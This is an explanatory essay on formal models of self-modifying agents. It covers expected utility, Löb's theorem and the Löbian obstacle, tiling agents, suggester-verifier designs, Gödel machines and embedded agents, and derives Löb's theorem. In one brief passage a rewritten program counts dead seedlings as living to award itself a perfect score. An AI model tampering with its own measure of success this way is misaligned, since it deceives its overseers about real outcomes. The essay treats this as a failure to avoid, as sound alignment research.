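# Formal models of self-modifying agents, and the reasoning such agents need in the physical world

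## Self-modifying agents and the formal logic used to model them

A self-modifying agent is a system that can choose to change its own program or the hardware that runs it. The idea is about as old as artificial intelligence research. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) trace it to the Dartmouth Proposal of 1955. They also cite I. J. Good's 1965 observation that a machine able to improve itself might set off a feedback loop, an "intelligence explosion".

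Since the early 2000s, researchers have written formal models of self-modifying agents. Many of these models use formal logic. The agent holds its beliefs as formulas and accepts a change to itself only when it can prove the change acceptable. Working systems modify themselves differently. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes language models that revise their own outputs, train on data they generated, and rewrite their own scaffolding, the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools. These systems learn about the world from observations, have limited time and memory, and run on hardware that can fail. It is unclear how much of the logical work applies to them, and explaining why requires some decision theory and some logic.

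### Agents, policies and expected utility

An agent receives observations and responds with actions. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent could make. For example, a robot that looks after a tray of seedlings might have a moisture sensor that reads either "dry" or "wet", and two actions, to water or to wait. It has four possible policies, and the obvious choice is to water when the sensor reads "dry" and wait when it reads "wet".

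Ranking them requires a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. Here, utility is the share of seedlings alive at the end of the week. Watering saves 0.9 of the seedlings if the soil is dry but only 0.4 if it is wet, because the rest rot. Waiting saves 0.2 if the soil is dry and all of them if it is wet. When the sensor reads "dry", the soil is dry nine times in ten.

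The expected utility of an action is the average of its possible utilities, weighted by their probabilities. After a dry reading, watering is worth 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28, so the robot should water. If wet readings are also right 90% of the time, then after a wet reading waiting is worth 0.92 and watering 0.45, so the robot should wait.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) build their model of self-modification on a simple scheme in which an agent makes one observation *o* and takes one action *a*. A function EU(*o*, *a*) gives the expected utility as a number between 0 and 1.

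### A rewrite as the building of a successor

The robot now has a third action, loading a new control program. Loading takes an hour, after which the new program takes a fresh reading and acts on it. Suppose the next reading will be "dry" with probability 0.8 and "wet" with probability 0.18, and that with probability 0.02 the installation breaks the controller and every seedling dies. The new program has a better pump routine, so its action is worth 0.95 after a dry reading and 0.9 after a wet one. Loading it is worth 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.18 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.922. This is more than the 0.85 from watering now, so the robot should rewrite itself.

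Suppose instead that the new program has a bug that swaps the two actions, so its choices are worth 0.2 and 0.4. The same calculation now gives 0.232, although the act of loading the program has not changed. The value of a rewrite depends almost entirely on what the rewritten agent does, so researchers model a rewrite as building a successor. The parent is the agent that decides, and the successor is whatever exists afterwards, whether the parent edited its own code or built a second machine.

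Fallenstein and Soares treat self-modification like any other action. In their model, an action determines both what the agent does externally, such as moving a robot's arm, and its internal state afterwards. Even leaving the code alone therefore counts as choosing a successor, one identical to the parent. An agent may eventually want a very different architecture, such as one spread over many computers with no single part identifiable as the agent, and a model that assumed a fixed design could not describe that change. Separate rules for internal and external actions would also leave a loophole, since an agent barred from editing its own code could build a device to edit it.

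The parent still has to judge the successor by the right standard. A program that counts dead seedlings as living would give itself a perfect 1.0 every week, whatever happened to the plants. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt et al., 2016) concludes that the possibility of self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its modifications and uses its current utility function to evaluate the future. A seedling robot that meets both conditions rejects the miscounting program, because its current utility function counts the dead plants as dead.

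Anticipating the consequences was easy here because the new program was a table with two lines. It gets hard when the successor is more intelligent than its parent, which is usually the reason for building it. A parent that could work out each of its successor's choices in advance would have little need for the successor. *Vingean Reflection*, by Fallenstein and Soares, studies how an agent can reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself. The parent can still hope for a general argument that the successor acts only on conclusions reached by a certain method, and that conclusions reached by that method are true. Formal logic is the standard tool for such arguments.

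### Provable, true, sound, consistent

A formal theory has a language, which consists of symbols and rules for which strings of them count as sentences. Some sentences are taken as starting points, called axioms, and rules of inference determine which new sentences follow from earlier ones. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences in the list by a rule of inference.

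Arithmetic is the usual example. Its language has a symbol 0 and a symbol S for "the next number after", so S(0) is 1 and S(S(0)) is 2. Two of its axioms are x + 0 = x and x + S(y) = S(x + y). We can prove that 1 + 1 = 2 by substituting S(0) for x and 0 for y in the second axiom, which gives S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0) + 0). By the first axiom, S(0) + 0 is S(0), so S(0) + S(0) = S(S(0)). A simple program can check a proof like this line by line, even if the proof was hard to find. Fallenstein and Soares mostly have in mind the theory ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can express nearly all of mathematics, including statements about what a given program will do.

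A sentence is provable in a theory if a proof of it exists there, and true if things are as it describes. A theory may prove false sentences and fail to prove true ones. It is sound if everything it proves is true, and consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. Every sound theory is consistent, since a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent theory can be unsound. For example, suppose the robot's theory has the axiom "whenever the sensor reads dry, the soil is dry", but one dry reading in ten is wrong. The axiom leads to no contradiction, so the theory is consistent, but the robot will prove something false about the soil after each wrong reading. A mathematician can study the consequences of such an axiom without asking what it is true of, but an agent that acts on them will sometimes overwater its seedlings and kill them.

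Inconsistency is worse, because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every sentence. An agent with an inconsistent theory could therefore find a proof in favour of any rewrite.

### Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem

A parent would like to know that its successor's reasoning is sound, but two theorems limit what a theory can prove about its own soundness. Both depend on the fact that a theory of arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. Sentences and proofs are finite strings of symbols, which can be coded as numbers, so "there is a proof of P" becomes a statement about numbers. Logicians abbreviate this statement as □P.

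Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931. The first theorem is that any consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of arithmetic has sentences in its language that it can neither prove nor disprove (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). If an agent waits for a proof before rewriting itself, failure to find one is therefore weak evidence that the rewrite is bad. The second theorem is that such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

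As the encyclopedia article *Provability Logic* recounts, Löb proved in 1953 that a sufficiently strong theory proves the sentence □P → P, "if P is provable, then P", only if it already proves P. This is so even though □P → P looks obvious for any theory one trusts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write the theorem as □(□P → P) → □P. Gödel's second theorem is the special case in which P is a plain falsehood such as 0 = 1, because "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1" amounts to "no contradiction is provable".

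Suppose a successor program departs from a safe default only when it has proved, in theory T, that the departure does at least as well. The parent, which also reasons in T, can read the successor's code and prove that it will do only what T proves acceptable. To approve the successor, the parent must also conclude that those actions will be acceptable. This requires inferring P from □P for sentences that the parent has not proved and, if the successor is any cleverer, perhaps could not find a way to prove. Löb's theorem rules out this inference in general. Because of this limitation, which researchers call the Löbian obstacle, a proof-based agent cannot use this natural argument to approve a successor that uses the same theory, even when the rewrite is obviously harmless.

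Adding the missing step as an axiom does not help, because a theory that asserts □P → P about itself for every P is inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares show that an agent relying on such a theory can put off a task forever, because each version expects a later one to do it. They call this the procrastination paradox.

### Agents outside their world and agents inside it

So far, the robot has been separate from its seedlings, receiving readings and taking actions. Most formal models of general intelligence separate the agent from its environment in this way, including AIXI, Marcus Hutter's uncomputable ideal agent. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic and give the example of Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller. He can model the whole game in his mind, and he never has to think about the brain he is using to play.

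Emmy, their other character, is an embedded agent, which means she lives inside the world she is trying to change. Demski and Garrabrant list four properties of such an agent. She has no clearly defined input and output channels, she is smaller than her environment, she can reason about herself and improve herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything else. Emmy can modify herself because she is made of parts, and she cannot hold a complete model of the world because she is smaller than it. Such a model would have to include a complete model of Emmy, and, as MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out, that self-model would have to be as big as the whole agent.

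An agent can rewrite itself without being embedded in its environment. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) moves from a self-modifying agent to an embedded one in three versions. In the first, the agent outputs an action and its next program at each step, and the environment responds only to the action. This agent modifies itself but is still dualistic. In the second, the agent only proposes its next program, and the environment returns the actual one, which may differ. In the third, the environment also carries out the agent's computations, so the amount of computation depends on the environment rather than on a separate time limit set by the modeller.

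For the robot, the stages correspond to ordinary mishaps: damp gets into the memory chip, the owner installs an update, and the pump and the processor drain the same battery. Orseau and Ring warn that an agent may tend towards highly risky behaviour if it does not recognise that something outside it might alter its memory or computing device.

### Deducing from given formulas and finding out

In a typical logical model, the agent starts with a description of the world. Fallenstein and Soares put essentially all of their agent's knowledge of its environment into the function EU. The agent has a definition of that function in the language of set theory from the start, so its only remaining task is deduction. In the seedling case, the axioms would include the 0.9 for the sensor and the survival rates for the plants.

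A learning system has to estimate the 0.9 from data. For example, the owner might have checked the soil with a finger after forty dry readings and found it dry thirty-six times. After forty more readings the estimate may be 0.8. A proof that started from 0.9 is still valid, but it may now support the wrong rewrite. The model may also leave out something nobody thought to measure. Soares and Fallenstein cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell in which a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection, had to make an oscillator. It used tracks on the circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The search would not have found that solution in a simulation that included only the features that seemed relevant, and a proof about such a simulation would not have covered it either.

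Learning systems also take time to think, which delays their actions. AIXI would, in Orseau and Ring's words, "compute forever, never taking any action at all". A robot that spends the night searching for a proof lets the soil dry out. Limited time also creates logical uncertainty, which is doubt about facts that follow from what an agent already knows but that it has not had time to work out. For example, an agent may have a program's full code and still not know whether the program ever swaps two actions. Alexei never has this kind of doubt, because he may wonder which game he is playing but always knows how a given game will respond to a given input.

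Fallenstein and Soares acknowledge that an agent that reasons about its environment through formal logic is unrealistic, but they defend it as a starting point for two reasons. First, although logic is poorly suited to reasoning about the physical environment, it is a natural tool for reasoning about source code, and they expect self-improving systems to use it wherever they need very high confidence in a property of a future version's code. Second, they expect the same difficulties to arise in frameworks without proofs. They cite a system by Christiano and colleagues that replaces proofs with probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle, but is subject to the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

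The first ground seems solid for the code itself, but it leaves open everything the code will encounter. The second holds only in part. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason probabilistically. They also sketch conditions under which agents that maximise expected utility "tile", meaning that they keep their properties from one version to the next. Some of the difficulties in logical models are therefore specific to proof, while others seem to arise from any sufficiently strong trust in a successor.

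### Questions to ask of a proposed rewrite

Anyone judging a proposed rewrite, whether of a seedling robot or something much larger, can consider the difficulties in this order.

1. How does the model describe the agent and its world, and what must a rewrite achieve to count as acceptable?
2. Can the parent trust the successor's reasoning, given that Löb's theorem blocks the most natural argument for doing so?
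3. Can the successor learn? It will act on readings that did not exist when the parent approved it.
4. Does the agent's picture of the world include the agent itself, as one more object that other things can affect?
5. Can the agent afford the reasoning, or will the time, memory and energy run out before the answer comes?
6. Will the hardware carry the change out? A proof about a program covers the machine only while the machine runs the program as written.
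7. If no proof is to be had, what other evidence is good enough to act on?

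## Writing down the agent, its world and its test for a rewrite

A test for a rewrite compares two futures, one in which the agent makes the change and one in which it does something else. A formal model of the test must therefore define how the future depends on the agent's program, how good each future is, and what the agent would do instead of the rewrite. Four models from 2003 to 2014 differ on these points, and a rewrite that passes in one may fail in another.

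### Two registers and a harmless default

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013), presents the simplest of the four. Its agents start with a complete description of a closed environment, which nothing can enter from outside. An agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action either reaches a stated goal or keeps to a harmless default.

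For example, suppose such an agent controls two registers, which are memory cells that each hold a number. Both start at 0. The goal is for the registers to hold two numbers that add up to 8 and multiply to 12. Reaching the goal pays $20, leaving the registers alone pays $0, and any other result costs $1,000. If one number is x, the other must be 8 − x, so x(8 − x) = 12, which gives x = 2 or x = 6. The agent should write 2 in one register and 6 in the other, in either order.

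| Registers afterwards | Sum | Product | Payoff | Does the action pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (left alone) | 0 | 0 | $0 | Yes, as the default |
| 2 and 6 | 8 | 12 | $20 | Yes, as the goal |
| 3 and 4 | 7 | 12 | −$1,000 | No |
| 4 and 4 | 8 | 16 | −$1,000 | No |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 0 | −$1,000 | No |

The agent can pass the test without knowing how to solve the equation. Once it has 2 and 6 as candidates, it can prove in a few lines that 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12. If it finds no pair with such a proof, it leaves the registers alone and loses nothing. This caution is sensible because a guess that is right with probability p is worth 20p − 1,000(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only if p is above 1,000/1,020, or about 98%.

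The same test applies when the agent builds a successor. If the successor's code is "write 2 in the first register and 6 in the second", the parent can follow the code line by line and prove that the successor will reach the goal. A more useful successor would look for the numbers itself and write only a pair that it had proved correct. The parent would then have to base its own proof on the successor's method, which leads to the Löbian obstacle.

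The criterion has a second weakness, unrelated to successors. It demands certainty about outcomes, so it works only in a world whose description rules out accidents. Suppose the mechanism that writes the numbers fails one time in a hundred and leaves something else in the registers. Writing 2 and 6 is then worth 0.99 × $20 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $9.80 on average. This is better than the default, but the agent cannot prove that it will reach the goal, so it does nothing. If the registers could also change by themselves, the agent could not even prove that leaving them alone keeps them at 0, so no action at all would pass.

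### A suggester, a verifier and a fallback

Fallenstein and Soares ask for a proof about expected utility instead of a proof about the outcome. Their agent has two parts and a fallback policy, which assigns a default action to every observation. The suggester is an intelligent component that the designers do not fully trust. Given an observation *o*, it either reports failure or proposes an action *a* together with a proof, in a theory T such as ZFC, of this inequality:

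EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, fallback action for *o*)

The verifier checks the proof. The agent takes action *a* if the proof is valid and the fallback action if it is invalid or missing.

The unreliable register writer can now pass. Utilities in this model run from 0 to 1, so let −$1,000 be 0 and $20 be 1. Leaving the registers alone then has a utility of 1,000/1,020, or about 0.980, and writing 2 and 6 has an expected utility of 0.99, so the inequality holds by a small margin. If the writer failed three times in a hundred, writing would have an expected utility of 0.97 and the agent would leave the registers alone. A small error in the failure rate can therefore reverse the result, and the verifier would not detect it, because it checks only whether the proof follows from the definition of EU.

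If the agent takes the fallback action, the two sides of the inequality are equal. Otherwise, T proves that the chosen action is at least as good. So anyone who believes that T proves only true sentences should believe that the agent's expected utility is at least as high as its fallback policy's. This guarantee doesn't depend on how the suggester works. The suggester could be a neural network that nobody understands, and a bad one would miss opportunities but wouldn't push expected utility below the fallback's.

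How useful the guarantee is depends on the fallback. If the seedling robot's fallback after a dry reading is "wait", worth 0.28, then watering (0.85) and loading the good new program (0.922) both pass, while loading the program that swaps the two actions (0.232) fails. The verifier does not compare proposals with each other, so if the suggester offers watering first, the robot waters and forgoes the better program. If the fallback were "water", only loading the good program would be an improvement.

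Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as a first fallback. They borrow their description of the aim from Ben Goertzel, a researcher in artificial general intelligence, who wants a system that is probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive. The suggester is meant to make the system beneficial, and the fallback is meant to keep it from being destructive. Doing nothing is unlikely to destroy the world, but it kills most of the seedlings when the soil is dry.

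The agent never has to calculate EU, so the function only needs a definition, whereas the suggester and the fallback policy have to be programs that the agent can run. We can often tell which of two quantities is larger without knowing either. For example, suppose two watering programs do the same thing, but one uses less battery power, and every use of the battery lowers utility. We can prove that the program that uses less power is at least as good without working out how many seedlings either will save. The proof would be short even if the definition of EU involved a sum over more soil conditions than any computer could list.

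In this model, a rewrite is an action *a* that leaves the agent with a new policy for its next observation. The expected utility of *a* is the utility of what the new policy would do, averaged over possible next observations, apart from a term for the case where the boundary between agent and environment breaks down. The parent then needs to know that the new fallback policy does at least as well as the old one, and that the successor does at least as well as its new fallback policy.

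The register example shows why the first fact needs checking. Suppose the agent can write only one register, writes 2 in it, and must leave the other to a successor. The fallback "leave the registers alone" was harmless when both held 0, but it now guarantees a loss of $1,000. A successor that inherits this fallback fails the check, while one whose fallback is "write 6 in the second register" passes. The second fact is harder to establish when the successor is itself a suggester and verifier, because the parent must then trust the proofs that the successor will accept.

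### The Gödel machine

In both models so far, the designer picks the default in advance. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) had compared a rewrite with a more demanding alternative, which is to keep the present program and let it keep searching for something better.

A Gödel machine has a single life, divided into time steps up to a last step T. Its state s is a string of bits that includes a clock, the latest input, the latest output and the program p. At the start, p has two parts that run side by side. One is an ordinary problem solver, such as a reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from rewards and deals with the environment. The other searches for proofs. The utility of a state is the expected sum of all the rewards still to come:

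u(s, Env) = E[ r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env ]

Here Env is the state of the environment, r is the reward at each step, and E is the expectation.

The proof searcher produces pairs, each consisting of a candidate program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, and a proof. It is looking for a proof of what he calls a target theorem. The theorem compares two versions of the machine at a time t₁ that differ in a single bit, the switchbit:

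u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0)

If the bit is 1, the machine hands control to *switchprog*, which may overwrite all of p, including the proof searcher. If the bit is 0, p keeps running and looking for other candidates. The theorem specifies a time because checking a proof and switching programs also take time. After finding a proof, the machine checks whether it can still set the bit before t₁, and if it is too late, it does not switch.

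The utility function in this model already accounts for thinking time, so no separate rule is needed. Axioms specify the resources, such as time, that each hardware instruction uses, and an hour of proof search takes an hour from the machine's remaining running time. Suppose the present program earns 1 unit of reward per hour. A candidate program would earn 1.2 per hour but stop searching, while continued search would find a program that earns 1.3 per hour after ten more hours. With 100 hours left, switching now yields 120 units and waiting yields 10 + 90 × 1.3 = 127, so the target theorem is false and the machine should keep searching. With 20 hours left, switching yields 24 and waiting yields 10 + 10 × 1.3 = 23, so the machine should switch.

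Schmidhuber illustrates the same point with a hungry agent. It is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty, and the shops close at 8.30. The agent has no time to find the best route to the supermarket, but it may be able to prove quickly that setting out now is better than staying at home. It can make this small change to its plans at once and settle the details on the way.

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem is that if the machine has proved a target theorem, running *switchprog* now is worth more than waiting for the proof searcher to find an alternative. Because the machine compares switching with waiting, it cannot settle for a small improvement when it would have done better to wait. Schmidhuber assumes that the machine's axioms are consistent, but a consistent theory can still prove a false target theorem, which would lead the machine to a rewrite that makes things worse. The argument needs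 sound axioms, at least for the sentences it uses.

The machine may rewrite its axioms and even its utility function, but only if the change is better according to its present utility function. In *Ultimate Cognition à la Gödel*, the journal version of the design, Schmidhuber (2009) also addresses the worry that a later rewrite might undo the good of an earlier one. The machine makes the first rewrite only if it can prove that the rewrite is useful when all the later rewrites it leads to are taken into account. This resolves the worry but requires a stronger proof, which has to cover the behaviour of programs that do not exist yet.

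Finding such a proof may take a very long time. The initial searcher tries out programs that write proofs, and gives each a probability P that falls with its length. In phase i it runs every program with P of at least 1/2^i for 2^i × P steps. A program with probability 1/8 gets one step in phase 3, two steps in phase 4 and 128 steps in phase 10. The total time is at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest suitable program needs. Computer scientists often ignore such constants, but this one grows with 1/P for that program. If the language has ten instructions and the right program is a hundred instructions long, 1/P is 10^100. A Gödel machine can speed up its own searcher, as Schmidhuber points out, but only after the slow searcher has found a proof that the change is worthwhile.

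Fallenstein and Soares recast the Gödel machine as a suggester and verifier whose fallback is to remain a suggester and verifier. They argue that this choice makes the target theorem very hard to prove. To show that a rewrite beats the fallback, the machine has to find an upper bound on what its unmodified self might achieve, and this requires establishing facts about its own proof system that it cannot prove. A fixed fallback such as "do nothing" is a lower standard, but the agent can prove things about it. Schmidhuber also offers a weaker target theorem with ≥ in place of >, so that the machine accepts any change that provably does no harm.

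### Programs as states of the world

Orseau and Ring give their agent no test for a rewrite. In the final version of their model, the agent has no separate actions and observations. A policy πₜ is the whole content of the agent's memory at time t, both code and data, and the environment reads it, runs it and writes to it. The environment turns one policy into the next with probability ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁), which may depend on all earlier policies. The model represents an agent editing its code, an agent storing a memory and an owner installing an update in the same way, as a step from one policy to another.

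The value of a history of policies is the expected utility of what will follow it:

V(π₁ … πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁ … πₜ₋₁) × [ γₜ u(π₁ … πₜ) + V(π₁ … πₜ) ]

The sum runs over all possible policies πₜ. The utility u lies between 0 and 1, and the weights γₜ, which add up to a finite total, determine how much each time step counts. The best first policy is the one with the highest value among those that are short enough:

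best π₁ = argmax V(π₁), over all π₁ of at most *l* bits

The limit *l* is the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write. Without it, the best first program might be infinitely long. The limit applies only to the first step, because afterwards the environment determines how much memory the agent has.

A program's value includes the effects of its later rewrites. Suppose that only weeks 2 and 3 matter for the seedlings, with a weight of 0.5 each. Program A never changes and keeps 0.6 of the seedlings alive each week. Program B keeps 0.5 alive in week 2, while it collects data. By week 3 it has rewritten itself, with probability 0.9 into a program that keeps 0.95 alive and with probability 0.1 into a broken program that keeps none alive. The value of A is 0.6. The value of B is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.6775, so the programmers should install B. B doesn't have to prove to them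 that its rewrite is safe, because its value already includes the risk of a bad rewrite. If B is longer than *l* bits, they have to install A instead.

Orseau and Ring's illustration is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square of cells, part of which is a pattern they call its heart. Utility is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may enter the square and destroy the heart. The best first policy is the starting arrangement of the square that gives the heart the longest expected survival. That arrangement may have to learn about gliders and avoid them, but it need not contain any representation of u or of the value it is maximising. The agent may also drift away from its original cells, and after the first step the line between agent and surroundings may disappear.

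Only the programmers who define the first program therefore make a genuine choice, as Orseau and Ring say. The definition also avoids the problem of self-reference, because it compares candidate programs from outside and picks the best. The chosen program may reason about itself well, badly or not at all. Fallenstein and Soares point out that a self-improving agent faces the programmers' problem again whenever it decides on its next version. It has to decide from inside the world, with ρ covering its own computations, so the problem of self-reference returns.

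### Where knowledge of the world enters

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent starts with complete information about its environment and can lack only proofs. In the register example, the contents of the registers and the effect of each action are among the agent's axioms or follow from them, and nothing that happens later can add to or correct those axioms.

Fallenstein and Soares let the agent make an observation before it acts, so the robot can have one proof for "dry" and another for "wet". The definition of EU includes what the reading indicates about the soil. It may also express uncertainty as a probability distribution over environments, and could in principle include the correct way to revise that distribution after each reading. The agent would then learn in the sense that its proofs depended on what it saw. But it could not discover that the distribution had left out the true environment.

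The Gödel machine has the most detailed account. Schmidhuber lists six groups of axioms:

- how the hardware moves from one state to the next;
- what rewards and costs follow from inputs, outputs and computation;
- how the environment may respond to the machine's outputs;
- the rules of arithmetic, probability and statistics;
- the initial state of the machine, including its program;
- the utility function.

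Five of the groups concern the machine, its rewards or mathematics. Most of the machine's assumptions about the rest of the world are in the environment axioms, which can be strong or weak. At one extreme, they describe how a completely predictable environment evolves. At the other, they specify only that the inputs come from some unknown distribution μ in a large set M, such as the set of all computable distributions. Weak axioms are more likely to be true, but they make proofs harder, because a claim has to hold for every μ in M, and that is harder to prove as M grows.

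The machine turns observations into theorems with an instruction called *state2theorem*, which reads part of its memory and adds the contents to the current proof with a time label. In Schmidhuber's example, the machine calls the instruction at time 7,770,000 and receives the theorem that bits 6 to 9 were 1001 at time 7,775,555. The difference of 5,555 steps is the time it took to check that the bits could be read and to read the clock. The machine can read the bits directly, so it need not derive the theorem from its initial state. It can learn a program's output in the same way, by running the program and reading the result, which is sometimes quicker than proving what the output will be.

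Some parts of memory change while the machine reads them, and the instruction has to skip those parts because it could otherwise produce contradictions. The theorems it produces are also only about memory. If the seedling robot were a Gödel machine, *state2theorem* would produce a theorem that a memory cell contained "dry" at a certain time. The robot would still need an environment axiom connecting the cell with the soil to conclude anything about the soil, and the 0.9 would have to come from that axiom or from a rule for estimating it from earlier readings.

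Schmidhuber considers the objection that formal proof makes no sense in an uncertain world. He answers that the machine only needs the standard axioms of probability, and that the machine learning literature contains many proofs about methods for random environments. Both points are correct. But those proofs rest on assumptions about where the data come from, and an engineer who uses them has to judge whether the assumptions fit the case. A Gödel machine has no such judgement unless its designers write it into the axioms, and then those axioms have to be right.

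In Orseau and Ring's model, ρ represents knowledge of the world. They recommend thinking of it as a mixture of all possible random environments, weighted by whatever the programmers know or think relevant. ρ could also be a single accurate model of the real world, but they concede that this is arguably unrealistic. The mixture can accommodate nearly any environment, which makes it a good definition of the aim, but it does little to help programmers find a program. They admit that "we greatly lack insight into ρ", by which they mean the universe we live in.

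### The case for starting with logic

The models therefore leave most of the empirical work to whoever supplies the axioms, the definition of EU or the distribution ρ. Fallenstein and Soares admit that a logical agent is unrealistic, but they start with one because, they say, logic suits source code and similar difficulties should arise without proofs. These two reasons look different once the models are written out.

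The registers illustrate the first reason. We can prove that a program writes 2 and then 6 from its text and the rules of the programming language, and testing would not establish this more firmly. But somebody has to measure the device to learn that its writing mechanism fails one time in a hundred. Fallenstein and Soares claim only that logic suits the first kind of fact. They also expect a self-improving agent to modify itself regularly while leaving most of its architecture intact most of the time, and proofs about code seem most promising for such modest changes. If two programs differ in one subroutine, a proof that the new subroutine returns the same answers sooner may be enough to justify the change, with very few assumptions about the world.

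They support the second reason with one example, Christiano and colleagues' probabilistic system, which still runs into the procrastination paradox. They also give a broader argument for caution about any agent that reasons about itself. The halting problem, Russell's paradox, Gödel's incompleteness theorems and Tarski's theorem that truth is undefinable show that a formal system has limited power to reason about itself, and that too much of this power quickly leads to inconsistency. These results make it reasonable to expect trouble when an agent has to reason about a successor as capable as itself. But they are not about agents that rewrite themselves, and they do not show that agents which rely on probabilities must have the same trouble.

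Some difficulties arise whether an agent reasons by proof or by estimate. An agent that has written 2 in the first register has to notice that its old default has become dangerous, and an agent that may keep searching has to decide when to stop, whatever it is searching for. Formal models are useful for finding such problems because the designer has to write down the default and what the agent loses by waiting, which an informal description can easily leave out. Fallenstein and Soares draw a similar lesson from the informal argument that an agent may trust a successor of its own design, which seemed sound to them until they tried to write it as a proof.

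## Proving that a successor's reasoning can be trusted

An agent could try to show that its successor will act well because the successor will act only on what it has proved. Fallenstein and Soares wrote this argument as a formal proof and found that the agent cannot prove one of the steps.

### The parent's proof, line by line

Suppose the seedling robot has just read "dry" and is considering a new control program. Both the robot and the program have a suggester and a verifier. The robot's fallback is to wait. The program's fallback is a simple rule, to water after a dry reading and wait after a wet one. The robot reasons in a theory T, and the program will reason in a theory T′. Before loading the program, the robot must prove that loading it is at least as good as waiting. The proof has six lines:

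1. Loading is worth whatever the new program's actions will be worth, averaged over the readings it may get, with an allowance for a failed installation.
2. If the new program only ever used its fallback, loading it would still be at least as good as waiting now.
3. After every reading, the new program either uses its fallback or takes an action that T′ proves to be at least as good.
4. If T′ proves that an action is at least as good as the fallback, then it is.
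5. After every reading, therefore, the new program's action is at least as good as its fallback.
6. Loading the program is therefore at least as good as waiting now.

Lines 1 and 2 are about the world. With the probabilities and survival rates used earlier, a program that only followed the simple rule would be worth 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.18 × 0.92, or about 0.85. Waiting now is worth 0.28, so line 2 holds.

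The robot gets line 3 from the program's source code, which shows that the program takes no action other than its fallback unless a proof has passed the checker. Lines 5 and 6 follow from the lines before them. Only line 4 still needs justification. It is the claim that T′ is sound, at least for sentences that compare an action with the fallback.

### Why the parent cannot check the actions one by one

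The robot would not need line 4 if it knew what the program would do. With only two possible readings, it could run the program on each and assess both answers. But if the new program uses a small camera with 100 × 100 black or white pixels, there are 2^10,000 possible pictures, a number with more than 3,000 digits, and the robot cannot try them all.

Similarly, the programmers of a strong chess program cannot predict its moves, or they could play as well as it does, but they have good reasons to expect it to win. Vingean reflection, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, also requires a statement that covers all of the successor's possible actions at once.

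*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, a 2013 reply to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's work, distinguishes between accepting another agent's judgement that one particular action is permissible and delegating to that agent. The paper explains that delegation is harder because the first agent has to affirm in advance that every such judgement the second might make will be correct.

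A general statement of this kind is sometimes easy to prove. For example, suppose a successor has to find two numbers with a given sum and product. If it tries one pair after another and checks each pair's sum and product before writing it down, its parent can prove that it will only ever write correct pairs. The parent doesn't need to know anything about the successor's theory, because the program checks each pair directly. The difficulty arises when the successor accepts any kind of proof, because the only thing its actions then have in common is that T′ proves them acceptable.

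### Deriving Löb's theorem

If the parent and the successor use the same theory, line 4 requires T to prove □P → P for sentences P that it has not proved, which Löb's theorem rules out. The derivation of the theorem uses three facts about provability, which *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) calls the Löb conditions:

- **Necessitation:** if T proves A, then T also proves □A. A proof is something that T can check.
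- **Axiom K:** T proves that if A → B and A are both provable, then B is provable. One proof can be attached to the other.
- **Axiom 4:** T proves □A → □□A. If there is a proof of A, then there is a proof that there is one.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. Gödel's coding of sentences as numbers lets us construct a sentence L that is equivalent in T to □L → P. In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then P".

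Now suppose that T proves □P → P. Then T proves each of the following lines:

1. L → (□L → P), by the construction of L.
2. □L → □(□L → P), from line 1 by necessitation and axiom K.
3. □L → (□□L → □P), from line 2 by axiom K.
4. □L → □□L, by axiom 4.
5. □L → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □L → P, from line 5 and the supposition that □P implies P.
7. L, because line 6 is what L amounts to.
8. □L, from line 7 by necessitation.
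9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

The derivation works for any statement P, including "watering seedlings with bleach does them no harm". A theory that proved "if this theory proves that bleach is harmless, then bleach is harmless" would also prove that bleach is harmless.

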